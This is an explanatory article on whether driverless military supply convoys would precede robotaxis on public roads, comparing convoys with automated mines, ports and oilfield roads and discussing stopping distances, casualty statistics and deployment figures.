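# Driverless military convoys and closed-route vehicles: whether they come before driverless cars on public roads, and how they are kept safe

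## What driverless convoys are, and the prediction that they would come first

A driverless convoy is a group of vehicles, usually supply trucks, that travel together, some or all with nobody at the wheel. Armies took up the idea because ambushes and roadside bombs kill the people who drive fuel, water and food to the front. Mining companies automated their trucks mainly to raise output and cut costs, and driverless trucks have hauled ore in open-pit mines since 2008. Convoy trucks and mine trucks both do much of their work away from city traffic, which is why many defence officials expected driverless vehicles to reach war zones before ordinary streets.

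### A supply convoy and a mine haul road

*Sustain the Mission Project* (Eady, Siegel and colleagues, 2009), a study for the US Army Environmental Policy Institute, describes the fuel convoy that Army planners took as typical for Iraq. Sixteen fuel trucks drive with four armed escort vehicles (gun trucks), and two Apache helicopters cover part of the way. The first leg runs 225 miles from Kuwait to Cedar II, a base in southern Iraq, and takes more than six hours at an average of 35 miles per hour. Each gun truck carries four soldiers, and each fuel truck carries a driver and a gunman, so moving 128,000 gallons of fuel takes at least 48 people on the ground. Beyond Cedar II, smaller trucks take the fuel over three more legs. Contractors do all the driving on the first leg, and soldiers do all of it on the last, which runs 25 miles to the brigade that uses the fuel. The brigade has nearly 4,000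 people and needs a delivery every second day.

One common plan for automating such a convoy is a leader-follower arrangement, in which soldiers drive the first truck and automated trucks repeat its path. *Sharing the Load* (2025), a paper on robot rovers that carry cargo together, calls such schemes hierarchical because the leader makes the planning decisions. It also covers a system by Zhao and colleagues that lets a follower leave the leader's track to avoid an obstacle. The Army showed trucks of this type at Fort Bliss, Texas, in 2019. According to Axios' *The Army steps up its pace on self-driving cars*, the plan was for two drivers in the first truck and about half a dozen unmanned trucks behind it. If two such lead trucks each had seven followers, four people could move the sixteen fuel trucks that take 32 people in the planners' version, though the sixteen soldiers in the gun trucks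 would still have to ride along.

A truck with nobody aboard is called an unmanned ground vehicle, whether it drives itself or a person steers it remotely. Steering it remotely over a communications link is called teleoperation. In trials, a safety driver often sits in the cab to watch the automated vehicle and take over when needed.

A mine haul road is a broad unpaved road between the pit, where shovels dig the ore, and the crusher or dump where trucks tip it. Many of the trucks carry more than 200 tonnes. An autonomous haulage system consists of driverless trucks, control software, a radio network and a control room. The software assigns a truck to a shovel and sends it a route. The truck drives there by satellite positioning, backs into place, takes its load, drives to the crusher, tips and returns. The system reserves a stretch of road ahead for that truck alone, called its permission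 line. People still drive graders, water carts and supervisors' pickups on the same road. The software draws an avoidance boundary around each of these vehicles, and a driverless truck stops if the boundary crosses its path. A truck that loses its radio link or finds a fault in its sensors makes a safe stop, which usually means it stands still with its brakes on.

The haul road is a closed route, a road or site whose operator controls who may enter. Ports and military bases are closed routes too. The road from Kuwait into Iraq was not, because Iraqi drivers and the people who planted the bombs used it.

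### The levels of driving automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. At Level 1 the system controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it controls both while the driver keeps watch. A Level 3 system does all the driving under stated conditions, but a person must take over when prompted. A Level 4 system also drives under stated conditions, but it doesn't need a person to take over and brings itself to a safe stop if something goes wrong. A Level 5 system does the same without limits on where or when.

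Those stated conditions are the vehicle's operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and traffic in which its makers intend it to drive itself. The level depends on who is responsible for the driving, not on how hard the driving is. A mine truck's domain may be a few miles of private road, while a robotaxi's may be a whole city with cyclists and schoolchildren in it. Both can be Level 4, because neither needs a human to take over inside its domain. SAE wrote the scale for roads open to the public, though people also apply it to mines. A truck with an empty cab can still be Level 0 if a person does all the driving remotely. A convoy follower reaches Level 4 only if it can stop safely without human help, in which case one condition of its domain is a crewed truck in front.

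### Early goals and races

The US Congress set the boldest early target in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2001, which made it a goal of the armed forces that one third of operational ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. The Army fell far short of this goal. The act referred to "unmanned, remotely controlled technology", so a teleoperated tank would have counted. The goal did not cover self-driving supply trucks, because they are not combat vehicles.

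In 2004 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, offered a $1 million prize for a vehicle that could drive itself 142 miles across the desert from California to Nevada. Fifteen teams entered and none finished. The next year 195 teams entered for a $2 million prize. Army Technology reports that five finished the course and Stanford University won. DARPA held the 2007 race, the Urban Challenge, in a mock town on a disused air base, where the vehicles had to obey traffic rules among other cars. That race had its largest effect outside the Army. Axios credits it with launching the careers of many of the executives who later built commercial driverless cars, and Army Technology's writer found it ironic that armed forces were so slow to use what DARPA had paid for.

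Forecasts for convoys nevertheless remained optimistic. *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (2016) listed unmanned ground convoys and cargo drones among the technologies "poised for significant impact" on military supply, and noted the overlap with civilian work on driverless cars.

### Griffin's prediction

The best-known version of the forecast came from Michael Griffin, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, who testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee on 18 April 2018. Senator Gary Peters of Michigan told him that a car able to drive itself through Washington or New York would be the "moonshot" for artificial intelligence, and asked about the Pentagon's planned AI centre. Griffin replied that the country would have "self-driving vehicles in theater for the Army", meaning in a war zone, before it had self-driving cars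 on the streets (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 115-847*, the official transcript). Military Times' *New Pentagon research chief is working on lasers, AI, hypersonic munitions* (2018) mistakenly places the remark before the House Armed Services Committee. Griffin made back-to-back appearances that week (Ambrose 2018), and the House hearing was a day earlier.

Griffin predicted which would come first but gave no dates. He described an automated supply vehicle with nobody aboard. He conceded that "we do not have that capability yet", but thought the Pentagon could get it fairly easily, using the same core technology that car companies were developing, and suggested it might be an early win. He did not say whether a trial in a war zone would count, or only fielding, which means issuing equipment to ordinary units for regular use. Nor did he say how many driverless cars, on how many streets, would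 count as their arrival. Read strictly, his prediction required the Army to field supply trucks that drive themselves with nobody aboard, and a follower truck that depends on a crewed truck ahead meets that only in part.

The forecast was easier to believe in April 2018 than it may be now. A month earlier, an Uber test car had struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and Transport Topics' *Pentagon Might Obtain Self-Driving Vehicles First* noted that most companies in the field had run into serious hurdles. Griffin gave two reasons for expecting the Army to have self-driving vehicles first.

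### The first reason: casualties among supply troops

Griffin told the senators that 52 percent of casualties "in theater" had come from soldiers "basically delivering the mail", by which he meant food, fuel and other supplies. He didn't say which war or years he meant, or give a source. He said that he had heard "the Secretary", then James Mattis, the secretary of defense, use the example and that he would put numbers on it, so the percentage was Griffin's addition. Mattis had worried about supply lines for years. According to Task & Purpose's *How the US military's reliance on fossil fuels puts troops in danger*, he asked Navy researchers in 2005 to free his troops from "the tether of fuel", and told Congress in 2011 that fuel lines let the enemy choose when and where to attack.

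Later writers repeated the number without adding evidence. *Autonomous transportation* (Henry, 2018), an article in the Army's logistics magazine, attributes it to Griffin. Axios wrote in 2019, without citing a source, that "more than half" of battlefield casualties occur during deliveries.

Griffin's share is four to five times as large as the one in an Army-sponsored estimate from nine years earlier. For that estimate, Eady and colleagues used data from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, which estimated that resupply had historically accounted for about 10 to 12 percent of all Army casualties. The Center counted just over 3,000 soldiers and civilians killed or wounded in resupply convoys in Iraq and Afghanistan from fiscal year 2003 to 2007. The toll in Iraq peaked at 994 in 2004 and fell to 263 in 2007, while in Afghanistan it rose from 5 to 75 over the period.

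Different definitions could explain some of the gap. Eady and colleagues counted people killed or wounded in action, which excludes road accidents, and Henry names collisions as a significant risk to supply troops. Griffin's figure would also be much higher if it included every attack on troops moving by road, including patrols, but this is a guess and does not fit his description, which was of deliveries. Until someone produces the data behind the 52 percent, the 10 to 12 percent is the better number to plan with because it has a stated source and definition.

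Eady and colleagues also calculated casualties per convoy. For fiscal year 2007, they assigned half of all resupply casualties to fuel and a fifth to water, matching the Army's estimate of each one's share of convoy cargo by volume. To estimate the number of fuel convoys, they divided the fuel the Army bought by 97,818 gallons, the capacity of an average sixteen-truck convoy. This gave 5,133 fuel convoys for Iraq. They used the same method for drinking water, then divided casualties by convoys to get the rates below.

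| Fiscal year 2007 | Casualties | Estimated convoys | Casualties per convoy | Convoys per casualty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, fuel | 132 | 5,133 | 0.026 | 38.5 |
| Iraq, water | 53 | 3,287 | 0.016 | about 62 |
| Afghanistan, fuel | 38 | 897 | 0.042 | 24 |
| Afghanistan, water | 15 | 438 | 0.034 | about 29 |

At the Iraqi fuel rate, a convoy that ran every second day for a year would have nearly five people killed or wounded on average. The rates are rough. The Army kept no count of its convoys, so Eady and colleagues assumed that every truck ran full. If many ran part-empty, there were more convoys and each was safer than the table suggests. The researchers had no separate convoy scenario for Afghanistan, so they used the Iraqi one. Splitting casualties by volume also assumes that a water truck is as likely to be attacked as a fuel truck.

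Griffin's first reason still holds. Convoys were easy to ambush because they had to keep to predictable routes on narrow roads (Breaking Defense, 2018), and Army Secretary Mark Esper described the run from Kuwait to Baghdad as one of the most dangerous duties of the Iraq War. But taking every supply driver off the road would have prevented only perhaps a tenth of the Army's casualties, and fewer if people still rode in the lead trucks and the escorts.

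### The second reason: a simpler driving task

Griffin also argued that the driving itself would be easier. He said a truck carrying supplies such as fuel in a war zone could manage with "a relatively simple AI driving algorithm", because pedestrians and road signs would not be a concern.

Within weeks Esper, who wanted the same trucks, took a different view of how hard the problem was. Cox (2018), in *Army Eyes Autonomous Convoys to Prevent Future Casualties*, reports him saying that it was "very complicated" because military vehicles must cope with off-road ground, obstacles such as trees, garbage or rocks, and an enemy. Axios added that war zones have no high-definition maps, roads may change from day to day or not exist, and any signs are often damaged or misleading. The engineers of NREC, Carnegie Mellon University's robotics centre, likewise said that the military, unlike the commercial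 car industry, must work in unknown and unstructured places. By 2020 researchers at RAND, a policy institute that often works for the Pentagon, judged that it might be many years before fully unmanned convoy vehicles could handle rough terrain or an attack. *Automatización de columnas de vehículos militares*, a page from Argentina's defence university, reprints their summary.

Military convoys can also meet the pedestrians Griffin mentioned. Charles Dunlap, a retired Air Force general who teaches law at Duke University, told Transport Topics that the military would still have to show that driverless vehicles posed no excessive risk to civilians caught up in the fighting. Griffin's description fits a mine or a fenced base much better than the road to Baghdad.

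### What remains to settle

Contrary to the forecast, Army convoys did not go driverless before public roads. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, while the Army was still narrowing down prototype trucks in 2025, according to OEM Off-Highway's *The Rise of Autonomous Convoy Vehicles*. Mines, however, had been running trucks without drivers for more than a decade by 2020.

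The other question, for whoever must run or approve these vehicles, is how to keep people safe around a heavy truck with nobody in it. The answer lies partly in the machines and the rules of the site, and partly in the safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Vehicles on closed sites and in war zones still need one. Karlyn Stanley, a lawyer at RAND, pointed out in 2018 that the Pentagon would still have to deal with safety, cybersecurity, privacy and liability, under rules that differ between the United States and the countries where its troops might go.

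## Judging whether a route is easier than a public road

Griffin's easy drive, with no pedestrians and no road signs, combines several properties that a real route may have separately. A planner can check eight of them one at a time. Six affect how hard the driving is: control over other road users, speed, repetition and mapping, surface and weather, freedom to stop, and whether anyone is trying to defeat the vehicle. The seventh, the cost and danger of using a human driver, determines how much it is worth spending to replace that driver. The eighth, who would be harmed, determines how reliable the vehicle must be before anyone should run it.

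### Control over other road users

An automated vehicle on a public road must cope with children, drunk drivers and people who have never met a driverless truck. The operator of a closed route can train everyone who enters, set the right of way and put a radio beacon on every vehicle. The software then has fewer kinds of behaviour to predict, and it receives the positions of most other vehicles by radio instead of working them out from camera and laser data. Steve Boyd, a transport consultant, told Defence and Security that companies were already selling automation for controlled places such as trailer yards, private mining and logging roads, fixed routes between warehouses, construction sites and farm fields.

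A fence does not guarantee this control. MSHA's *Haul Road Inspection Handbook* (1999) tells US mine safety inspectors to pay special attention to places where public roads cross mine roads, because outside drivers may underestimate the speed of mining trucks and not know about their blind spots. For planning purposes, such a crossing counts as a public road. The site's own staff also still work around the trucks. *Mine Planning Adaptations for the Integration of Autonomous Haulage Systems* (Chimbwanda, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 journal articles and concluded that driverless haulage shifts risk from the cab to the people who inspect, maintain and supervise the trucks.

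### Speed and stopping distance

Speed matters mainly because it sets how far ahead the sensors must detect an obstacle. A truck's stopping distance has two parts, the distance it covers before the brakes take hold and the distance it covers while braking:

d = vt + v² / (2g(f + G))

Here v is the speed, t the reaction time, g the acceleration of gravity (9.81 m/s²), f the friction that the brakes and tyres can achieve, and G the slope, which is negative downhill. The braking term comes from a University of Idaho engineering page.

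The figures below are illustrative and assume a reaction time of 1 second. On level ground, a friction coefficient of 0.3 means braking at 0.3 g, which slows the vehicle by 2.94 metres per second every second.

| Illustrative case | Reaction | Braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h, 0.3 g | 11 m | 21 m | 32 m |
| 105 km/h, 0.3 g | 29 m | 145 m | 174 m |
| 40 km/h, slippery haul road, 0.15 g | 11 m | 42 m | 53 m |
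| 40 km/h, same slippery road, 10 percent downhill | 11 m | 126 m | 137 m |

From 40 to 105 km/h, speed rises 2.6 times but stopping distance rises 5.4 times, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. In the last row, the slope cancels two thirds of the truck's already low grip, so at 40 km/h it needs nearly as much road to stop as a highway truck.

The inputs are realistic but favour short stopping distances. MSHA treats 0.30 as a reasonable average for the brakes of a loaded truck. It uses a reaction time of 1 second for brake tests, in which the driver expects to stop, and 2.5 seconds for ordinary driving. NZFOA's *Calculating the safe stopping distance*, part of the New Zealand forest owners' road manual, assumes 2.0 seconds. A computer may well react faster than a person, but MSHA allows another 0.5 to 2.5 seconds for the brakes to respond, depending on the truck's weight.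 In the handbook's worked example, a loaded 60-ton truck doing 25 miles per hour (40 km/h) on a 4 percent slope needs 226 feet (69 metres) to stop. That is more than twice the 32 metres in the table, so a planner should treat 32 metres as the best case and measure the real truck's stopping distance.

The handbook's basic rule is that drivers must always be able to stop within the distance they can see. For a driverless truck, that distance is the range at which its sensors can reliably recognise an obstacle. A lidar (laser scanner) with beams 0.2 degrees apart hits a person half a metre wide with four or five beams at 32 metres, but with one or none at 174 metres, and a single return could just as well be dust. For each extra second the software takes to confirm a detection, the truck travels 11 metres at 40 km/h and 29 metres at 105 km/h.

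Longer-range sensors don't help where a bend or the crest of a hill hides the road. MSHA prefers that mines cut back the bank or flatten the crest rather than lower the speed, because a driver may forget to slow down. This is much less of a concern with driverless trucks, since a speed limit in the software applies on every trip. Slowing down is therefore a simple way to make a closed route easier, if the operator can accept the lost output. On a highway, though, a truck doing 40 km/h would endanger the vehicles behind it.

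Off-road, sensing limits vehicles to much lower speeds. *AlphaTruck* (Rana, Thorpe and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-kilogram research vehicle that the University of Texas built with the Army Research Laboratory. It drives itself over rocks, roots and ruts at 6 to 10 metres per second (22 to 36 km/h). Above that speed, the sensor data smear, which worsens the vehicle's estimate of its own movement, and the vehicle can't sense far enough ahead to react in time.

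### Repetition and maps

A haul truck may cover the same few kilometres dozens of times a day. If it brakes for no reason at one corner, engineers can find the cause and fix it, and the truck benefits on its next trip. A convoy that supplies its brigade every second day makes about 180 deliveries a year, so its engineers would learn far more slowly. Repetition is also dangerous in war, because the routes the software handles best are predictable and easy to ambush.

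Bernard Theisen, who ran ground robotics at the Army's vehicle research centre, said in GPS World's *Developing systems to automate moving groups of trucks* that nearly all commercial trucks that follow each other closely in groups use roads mapped to the centimetre, with phone coverage and excellent satellite signals. He said the Army must design for "no comms, no prior data, and no infrastructure". Even where the Army has a map, it can go out of date overnight if a bridge is destroyed or a fallen building blocks a street.

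A mine's roads also move as the digging advances, but the people who move them can update the map the same day. A road can change often and still be easier for the software, as long as someone reports each change. Recorded routes also depend on knowing about changes. Alberto Lacaze, co-founder of Robotic Research, which supplied the Army's convoy software, said that in some tests the lead truck had driven the road months before the followers. The convoy then doesn't need a crewed lead truck on the day, but this works only if nothing important has happened to the road since the recording.

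### Surface and weather

Closed routes often have worse surfaces than highways. Dry concrete can have a coefficient of friction of up to 0.9 and ice less than 0.10, and MSHA's stopping tables for mines cover values from 0.15 to 0.6. Safety Solutions' *Friction* explains that a haul road with a lot of clay grips well when dry but becomes hazardously slippery when wet. Both rain and the mine's water carts, which spray the road to keep dust down, can make it wet. A road of coarse crushed basalt grips well wet or dry.

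The mine's advantage is that one organisation runs both the trucks and the road, whereas an army on the move uses the roads it finds. The mine operator can resurface the road, tell the software where the water cart has just been, or stop the fleet in a storm. Thompson and Malekzehtab, writing about underground mine roads, argue that the roadway becomes even more critical once the vehicles are autonomous, because their makers want a predictable and controlled environment.

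Mud and snow are hard for convoys because a truck's response to its brakes and steering changes with the ground, and a follower may be unable to copy the leader's movements. In *Truck Platooning* (2023), a study of convoy automation for European armies, Juling considers a human driver in every truck a definite advantage in such conditions. Rana and colleagues still test on real ground because tyre friction and the way soil gives under a wheel are hard to measure and differ from site to site. A braking figure from one site is therefore weak evidence about another. Dust, smoke, rain and mud also degrade cameras and lidar, so bad weather can lengthen the stopping distance while shortening the sensing range.

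### Freedom to stop

When a driverless vehicle meets a situation its software can't handle, the simplest response is to stop, but how safe that is depends on the route. In a mine, a stopped truck reduces production somewhat, and the control system can hold the trucks behind it. On a highway, a stopped truck blocks a lane in which other drivers may need 174 metres or more to stop.

Stopping may be the most dangerous choice under fire. Shawn McKay, the engineer who led RAND's study of automated convoys, said in RAND's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology May Improve Safety for U.S. Army Convoys* (2020) that if one truck halts at an obstacle it can't handle, the whole convoy becomes vulnerable. Juling says the trucks behind should be able to regroup and carry on, whether by themselves, by remote control or with a supervising driver. Kevin Mills, a senior official at the Army's vehicle research centre,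 told the defence journalist Osborn (2022) that the Army was still working out with soldiers what to do when an unmanned vehicle breaks down.

### What the human driver costs and risks

High driver costs or danger to drivers can justify better sensors, better roads and a larger control room, though they don't in themselves make the road simpler. Chimbwanda and colleagues report that a crewed mine truck needs 4.5 people to keep it running and a driverless one fewer than 0.8. They also report that each of Rio Tinto's driverless trucks worked 700 hours longer in 2017 than a crewed truck, at 15 percent lower operating cost. Many mines are also remote and struggle to find staff. A port or depot next to a city probably gains less per driver.

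The main benefit of automating convoys is saving lives, and automation doesn't always reduce the number of soldiers involved. *The Road Ahead Is Unmanned* (Luber and Navas, 2025), a Harvard paper that urges the Pentagon to buy self-driving vehicles quickly, describes a "one robot, two soldiers" problem. In several field experiments, the robot needed more human effort than it replaced, because it required remote driving, drone cover or an escort. A planner should count everyone needed to move the truck, including control-room staff and escorts.

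### Who bears the harm

A truck with an empty cab can injure only people outside it. In a mine, these are mostly employees and contractors, whom the operator can train and warn. Civilians beside a supply road have not agreed to the risk and may not know that the trucks are driverless.

An army can reasonably accept more risk than a trucking company of losing a truck and its cargo, but not of running over a villager. Luber and Navas call unmanned trucks a "risk-tolerant" way to deliver supplies where commanders would not send a crew. Dunlap's point about civilians applies just as much when nobody is aboard. A planner should therefore set two limits, one for losing equipment and a much stricter one for hurting bystanders.

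### Whether anyone is trying to defeat the vehicle

Rain and potholes occur more or less by chance, so test miles give a fair idea of how often they will cause trouble. An enemy, however, looks for the conditions in which a truck fails and creates them on purpose, which makes past performance a poor guide, particularly once the enemy has watched a few convoys.

If a truck stops for any solid object in its lane, an enemy can stop a convoy with a few crates. Lidar and radar send out light or radio waves, which an enemy can jam or use to find the truck. Luber and Navas note that units near the enemy may have to switch these sensors off, although safe driving on ordinary roads needs them alongside cameras. They add that an unusual-looking vehicle quickly attracts fire. The software is weakest on rare sights such as a partly buried bomb or an injured soldier lying in the road, and realistic training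 data for them are scarce.

Driverless trucks in mines could also be attacked. Chimbwanda and colleagues list fake satellite signals and attacks on the radio network among the dangers to driverless haulage. But a mine can fence and guard its site and encrypt its radio traffic, and few people have a reason to attack trucks carrying ore.

### Six settings compared

The ratings below are judgements about typical sites, made by applying the eight factors, and any real site may differ from its type.

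| Factor | Open-pit mine | Port yard | Private industrial road | Army base | Rear-area convoy on civilian roads | Convoy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over other road users | Strong | Strong, though outside trucks may call | Strong, except at public crossings | Fair: gates, but many people on foot | Weak | Almost none |
| Speed | Low | Very low | Medium to high | Low | High | Whatever survival requires |
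| Repetition and maps | High | High | High | High | Fair: good maps, varied trips | Low: roads change overnight |
| Surface and weather | Rough, but the operator repairs it | Paved | Often unpaved, but the operator repairs it | Mostly paved | Paved, with possible detours | Craters, rubble, mud |
| Freedom to stop | Good | Good | Good, except at crossings | Good | Limited by traffic behind | Very poor |
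| Gain from removing the driver | High: cost | Moderate: cost | High: long, dull trips | Low | Moderate: driver shortages | Very high: lives |
| Who bears the harm | Workers | Workers | Workers, and the public at crossings | Soldiers, staff, visitors | The public | Soldiers and nearby civilians |
| Opponents | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Few in peacetime | Some, mainly cyberattack | Certain |

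The factors don't matter equally, so a planner should not just add up the columns. It makes sense to settle first whether the vehicle can stop safely and whether the operator can control the other road users. A good map doesn't make up for a vehicle that can't stop safely, because the map will eventually be wrong and the vehicle will then have no safe option. If the operator can't control the other road users, the vehicle must handle them as well as a public-road vehicle would, even if it is a military vehicle.

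The three army columns differ from one another more than the army base differs from the port. "Military" refers to who owns the truck, and "closed route" to who controls the road. A mine and a fenced base are both closed, though only the base is military. A supply convoy on a German motorway is military but shares the road with commuters. Luber and Navas report that energy companies already run driverless trucks continuously on private roads in the Permian Basin, an oil region of Texas and New Mexico. They say that automated vehicles, whoever owns them, do well on roads, training areas and prepared bases but struggle with rubble, soft soil and narrow alleys.

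A closed route can also become harder to drive even if its boundaries stay the same. When a base comes under drone attack, its vehicles face an opponent and have much less freedom to stop. Juling warns that even a convoy far behind the front must be ready to leave the paved road at short notice, for example if a bridge is down.

### Are convoys an easy case?

The details of a real convoy strengthen Griffin's argument. The trucks are slower than highway freight. The planners' fuel convoy averaged 35 miles per hour (56 km/h), and at a steady 56 km/h the stopping formula gives about 57 metres, a third of the highway figure. A person can also lead, so the followers don't have to decide where to go. Theisen described three unmanned trucks as the normal number behind a crewed one, and by 2022 Mills reported prototypes with up to ten. The technology carries over as well, since software that drives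 commercial trucks on highways has also driven a military pickup, according to Luber and Navas. Lacaze pointed out that most military convoys carry supplies to bases in areas with some infrastructure, rather than crossing war-torn country.

Engineers reply that the army can't choose its roads. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, told Defence and Security that convoys "may have to go anywhere", so the software can't count on known routes, road markings or traffic rules. McKay described a combat zone with very poor roads and markings, open terrain and herds of animals, and said developers had mostly tested the technology amid "well-manicured infrastructure". Lacaze said most commercial vehicles don't check for craters in the road, but military ones must.

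A human-driven lead vehicle mainly shows that the road was passable a few seconds earlier. Juling gives the usual spacing of an open column as 80 to 200 metres. At 56 km/h, a follower 100 metres back reaches the same spot more than six seconds after the leader, which is enough time for a goat, a child or a car to get in between. The follower therefore needs its own obstacle detection, which must work far enough ahead for it to stop in time.

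The engineers' complaint about off-road driving is old, and the gap with road driving has narrowed. In the National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), a panel named perception for driving as the Army's highest priority and found almost no ability to drive on unstructured roads. By 2022 Mills said that the Army could do it "pretty well" away from the enemy on ground that wasn't too severe. Luber and Navas, who want the Pentagon to stop buying ground vehicles without autonomous capabilities, conceded in 2025 that driving off-road was harder than on roads.

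Much of the disagreement comes from Griffin and McKay having different convoys in mind. The easy drive Griffin describes comes closest to a rear-area convoy on good roads with a crewed truck in front, while McKay's description fits a convoy in a combat zone. But Griffin argued that automation was urgent because of casualties, and those happen mainly in combat zones, so the convoys that are easiest to automate are mostly the ones in which drivers are least likely to be killed.

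## Checking which settings went driverless first

Griffin compared war zones with city streets. The table below adds ports and mines, the clearest cases of sites whose operators control the traffic. It dates each setting from the start of regular work with no safety driver aboard, not counting trials or trucks whose safety driver has only moved to another seat. It marks teleoperated vehicles separately because they have nobody aboard but do not drive themselves.

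| Setting | First regular work without a driver aboard | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Container ports | June 1993, Rotterdam | About 26 terminals with driverless vehicles in 2025 |
| Open-pit mines | January 2008, Codelco, Chile | Roughly 5,700 to 7,800 trucks in mid-2026 |
| Robotaxis | October 2020, Phoenix | 4,000 to 4,500 cars at Waymo alone in October 2026 |
| Private oilfield roads | December 2024, Permian Basin | 37 Kodiak trucks at the end of September 2026 |
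| Highway freight | Spring 2025, Dallas to Houston | Early service by Aurora; Kodiak close to its first run |
| Front-line supply in Ukraine | In large numbers from about 2025, mostly teleoperated | Thousands of missions a month in 2026 |
| US Army supply convoys | None | Prototypes in 2025 |

Ports went driverless 27 years before robotaxis arrived, and mines almost 13 years before. Private oilfield roads are also closed routes, but they went driverless four years after robotaxis, so being closed to the public was not enough by itself to put a route ahead of public roads.

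### Ports, from 1993

The Rotterdam terminal operator ECT began studying automation in 1983, hoping to cope with rising wages, growing volumes and uneven workloads. Its contract with its largest customer, the American shipping line Sea-Land, was due to expire in 1990, and rival ports were bidding for the business. According to ECT (2023), the operator proposed a fully automated terminal rather than trying to offer the lowest price. Sea-Land accepted in December 1987.

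The vehicles ECT needed did not exist yet. From the summer of 1988, its engineers tested one driverless carrier and one automatic stacking crane separately, then ran them together and added more. Test ships docked in late 1992 and helped expose software faults. The terminal opened on 25 June 1993. The driverless carriers moved containers between the quay cranes and the stacking cranes around the clock. A crane team needed three people, compared with eight at a conventional terminal.

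ECT could plan the quay, the cranes, the vehicles and the staff's jobs together, which spared the vehicles most of the problems of an ordinary road but made the system hard to copy at a working port. More than thirty years later, only a small minority of ports have followed. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Automated Container Terminals, 2025* (2025) lists 76 terminals with some automation, about 9 percent of the 850 or so main ones, and notes that the list is probably incomplete. Fifty of them automate only the cranes in the stacking yard. The other 26, about 3 percent of the main terminals, also move containers across the site without drivers. A chart by Rodrigue (2025), *Automated Container Terminals, Total Hectares, 2025*, gives the same number. These 26 tend to be large, averaging over 90 hectares against 52 for all terminals, probably because a big site spreads the cost of the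 system over more containers.

Individual fleets range from dozens to the low hundreds of vehicles. ECT's Euromax terminal in Rotterdam ordered 96 driverless carriers in 2005 and 42 battery-powered ones in 2025 (Industry EMEA, *Konecranes to Electrify ECT Rotterdam with Automated Transport*). A competing terminal nearby will have more than 140 once it receives the 71 it ordered in 2024 (Forkliftaction, *Maasvlakte II (MVII) terminal places large AGV order*, 2024).

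Newer driverless port trucks can work among crewed vehicles, so a port can introduce them without first clearing the quay of other traffic. Felixstowe, Britain's largest container port, has ordered enough of them to bring its fleet to 100, and says it was the first in Europe to use driverless trucks in mixed traffic (Trans.info's *Felixstowe to expand autonomous truck fleet to 100 units*). Westwell, their Chinese maker, says its worldwide fleet is nearly a thousand.

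### Mines, from 2008

Komatsu, the Japanese maker of mining trucks, began a trial of driverless trucks at a copper mine of the Chilean state company Codelco in 2005 and started commercial service there in January 2008 (Komatsu, 2018). Rio Tinto's iron ore mine in Western Australia followed late that year. Codelco has a better claim to being first than Rio Tinto, which people often name as the pioneer. A Komatsu manager quoted in AlCircle's *Rio Tinto welcomes 300th Komatsu autonomous haulage truck at Pilbara operations, WA* called the 2008 work at Rio Tinto a trial, and the agreement to deploy 150 trucks dates from 2011. Codelco's Gabriela Mistral mine was also the first where every haul truck was driverless. Its trucks had moved 1 billion tonnes by July 2023, according to International Mining's *AHS longevity in action* (2023).

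Driverless haulage then grew slowly for a decade. Komatsu had just over 100 driverless trucks at work in January 2018. It commissioned its 1,000th in April 2026, a truck that carries 290 tonnes at a gold mine in Nevada (Komatsu, 2026).

The longest run of world totals comes from GlobalData, a market research company. The trade publication Mining Technology carried the figures below for 2021, 2022, 2024 and 2025. The 2023 figures appeared in a report by S&P Global (2023), and the latest are from GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026).

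| Date | World | Australia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 769 | 561 | no figure |
| May 2022 | 1,068 | 706 | 69 |
| May 2023 | nearly 1,600 | 975 | no figure |
| July 2024 | 2,080 | 927 | 562 |
| July 2025 | 3,832 | 1,024 | 2,090 |
| July 2026 | 5,684 | no figure | 3,843 |

China accounts for about 95 percent of the growth in the last year. The rest of the world went from 1,742 trucks to only 1,841. Growth has been faster than forecast. In 2022 GlobalData expected the world total to pass 1,800 by the end of 2025, but it had done so by mid-2024. In 2025 Mining Technology reported an expected total of close to 5,000 by the end of 2030, and the industry passed that within a year.

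These totals are inexact. GlobalData includes "autonomous-ready" trucks, which are equipped for driverless work but may still have drivers, so the number of driverless trucks outside China may be lower. In China, its total seems too low. EACON's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports over 3,100 active trucks running the company's software. Its competitor CiDi has more than 1,700 vehicles at 30 mines and quarries, according to TechNode's *CiDi targets overseas growth for autonomous mining equipment* (2026). Together, the two suppliers have about 4,800 vehicles, few of them abroad, which is nearly a thousand more than GlobalData counts in all of China.

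EACON estimates from its own research that China had about 6,000 active trucks on 30 June 2026, about 1,500 of them new that year. EACON measures its market share against this total, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate it. Adding the 1,841 trucks GlobalData counted outside China gives a world total of about 7,800, which is probably closer to the truth than 5,684.

Delivery figures don't show how many trucks are in use. CiDi reports shipping more than 1,900 trucks by June 2026, but Pitts (2026) points out that this is a running total of deliveries, not an audited count of trucks at work. An earlier figure of 4,100 for China from CNMRA, which covers the country's mobile-robot industry, also counts deliveries and includes test vehicles.

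Government policy explains much of the Chinese growth. In *Autonomous mining's next challenge* (Cooper, 2026), Albert Hu, CiDi's chief executive, says officials set targets for the share of driverless equipment by region and year. New coal mine safety rules, in force since February 2026, also encourage its use. *Autonomous electric trucks drive China's shift to smart, green mining*, by Chen, Cheng and colleagues, cites national coal association figures that put the driverless fleet at the country's open-pit coal mines at 88 vehicles in 2020 and over 4,000 five years later.

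However, the association's forecast for 2026 was too high. The Express Tribune's *China launches 100 AI-powered mining trucks in global first for automation* gives it as 10,000 trucks. To reach that number from 6,000 in June, mines would have to add trucks more than two and a half times as fast as they did in the first half of the year.

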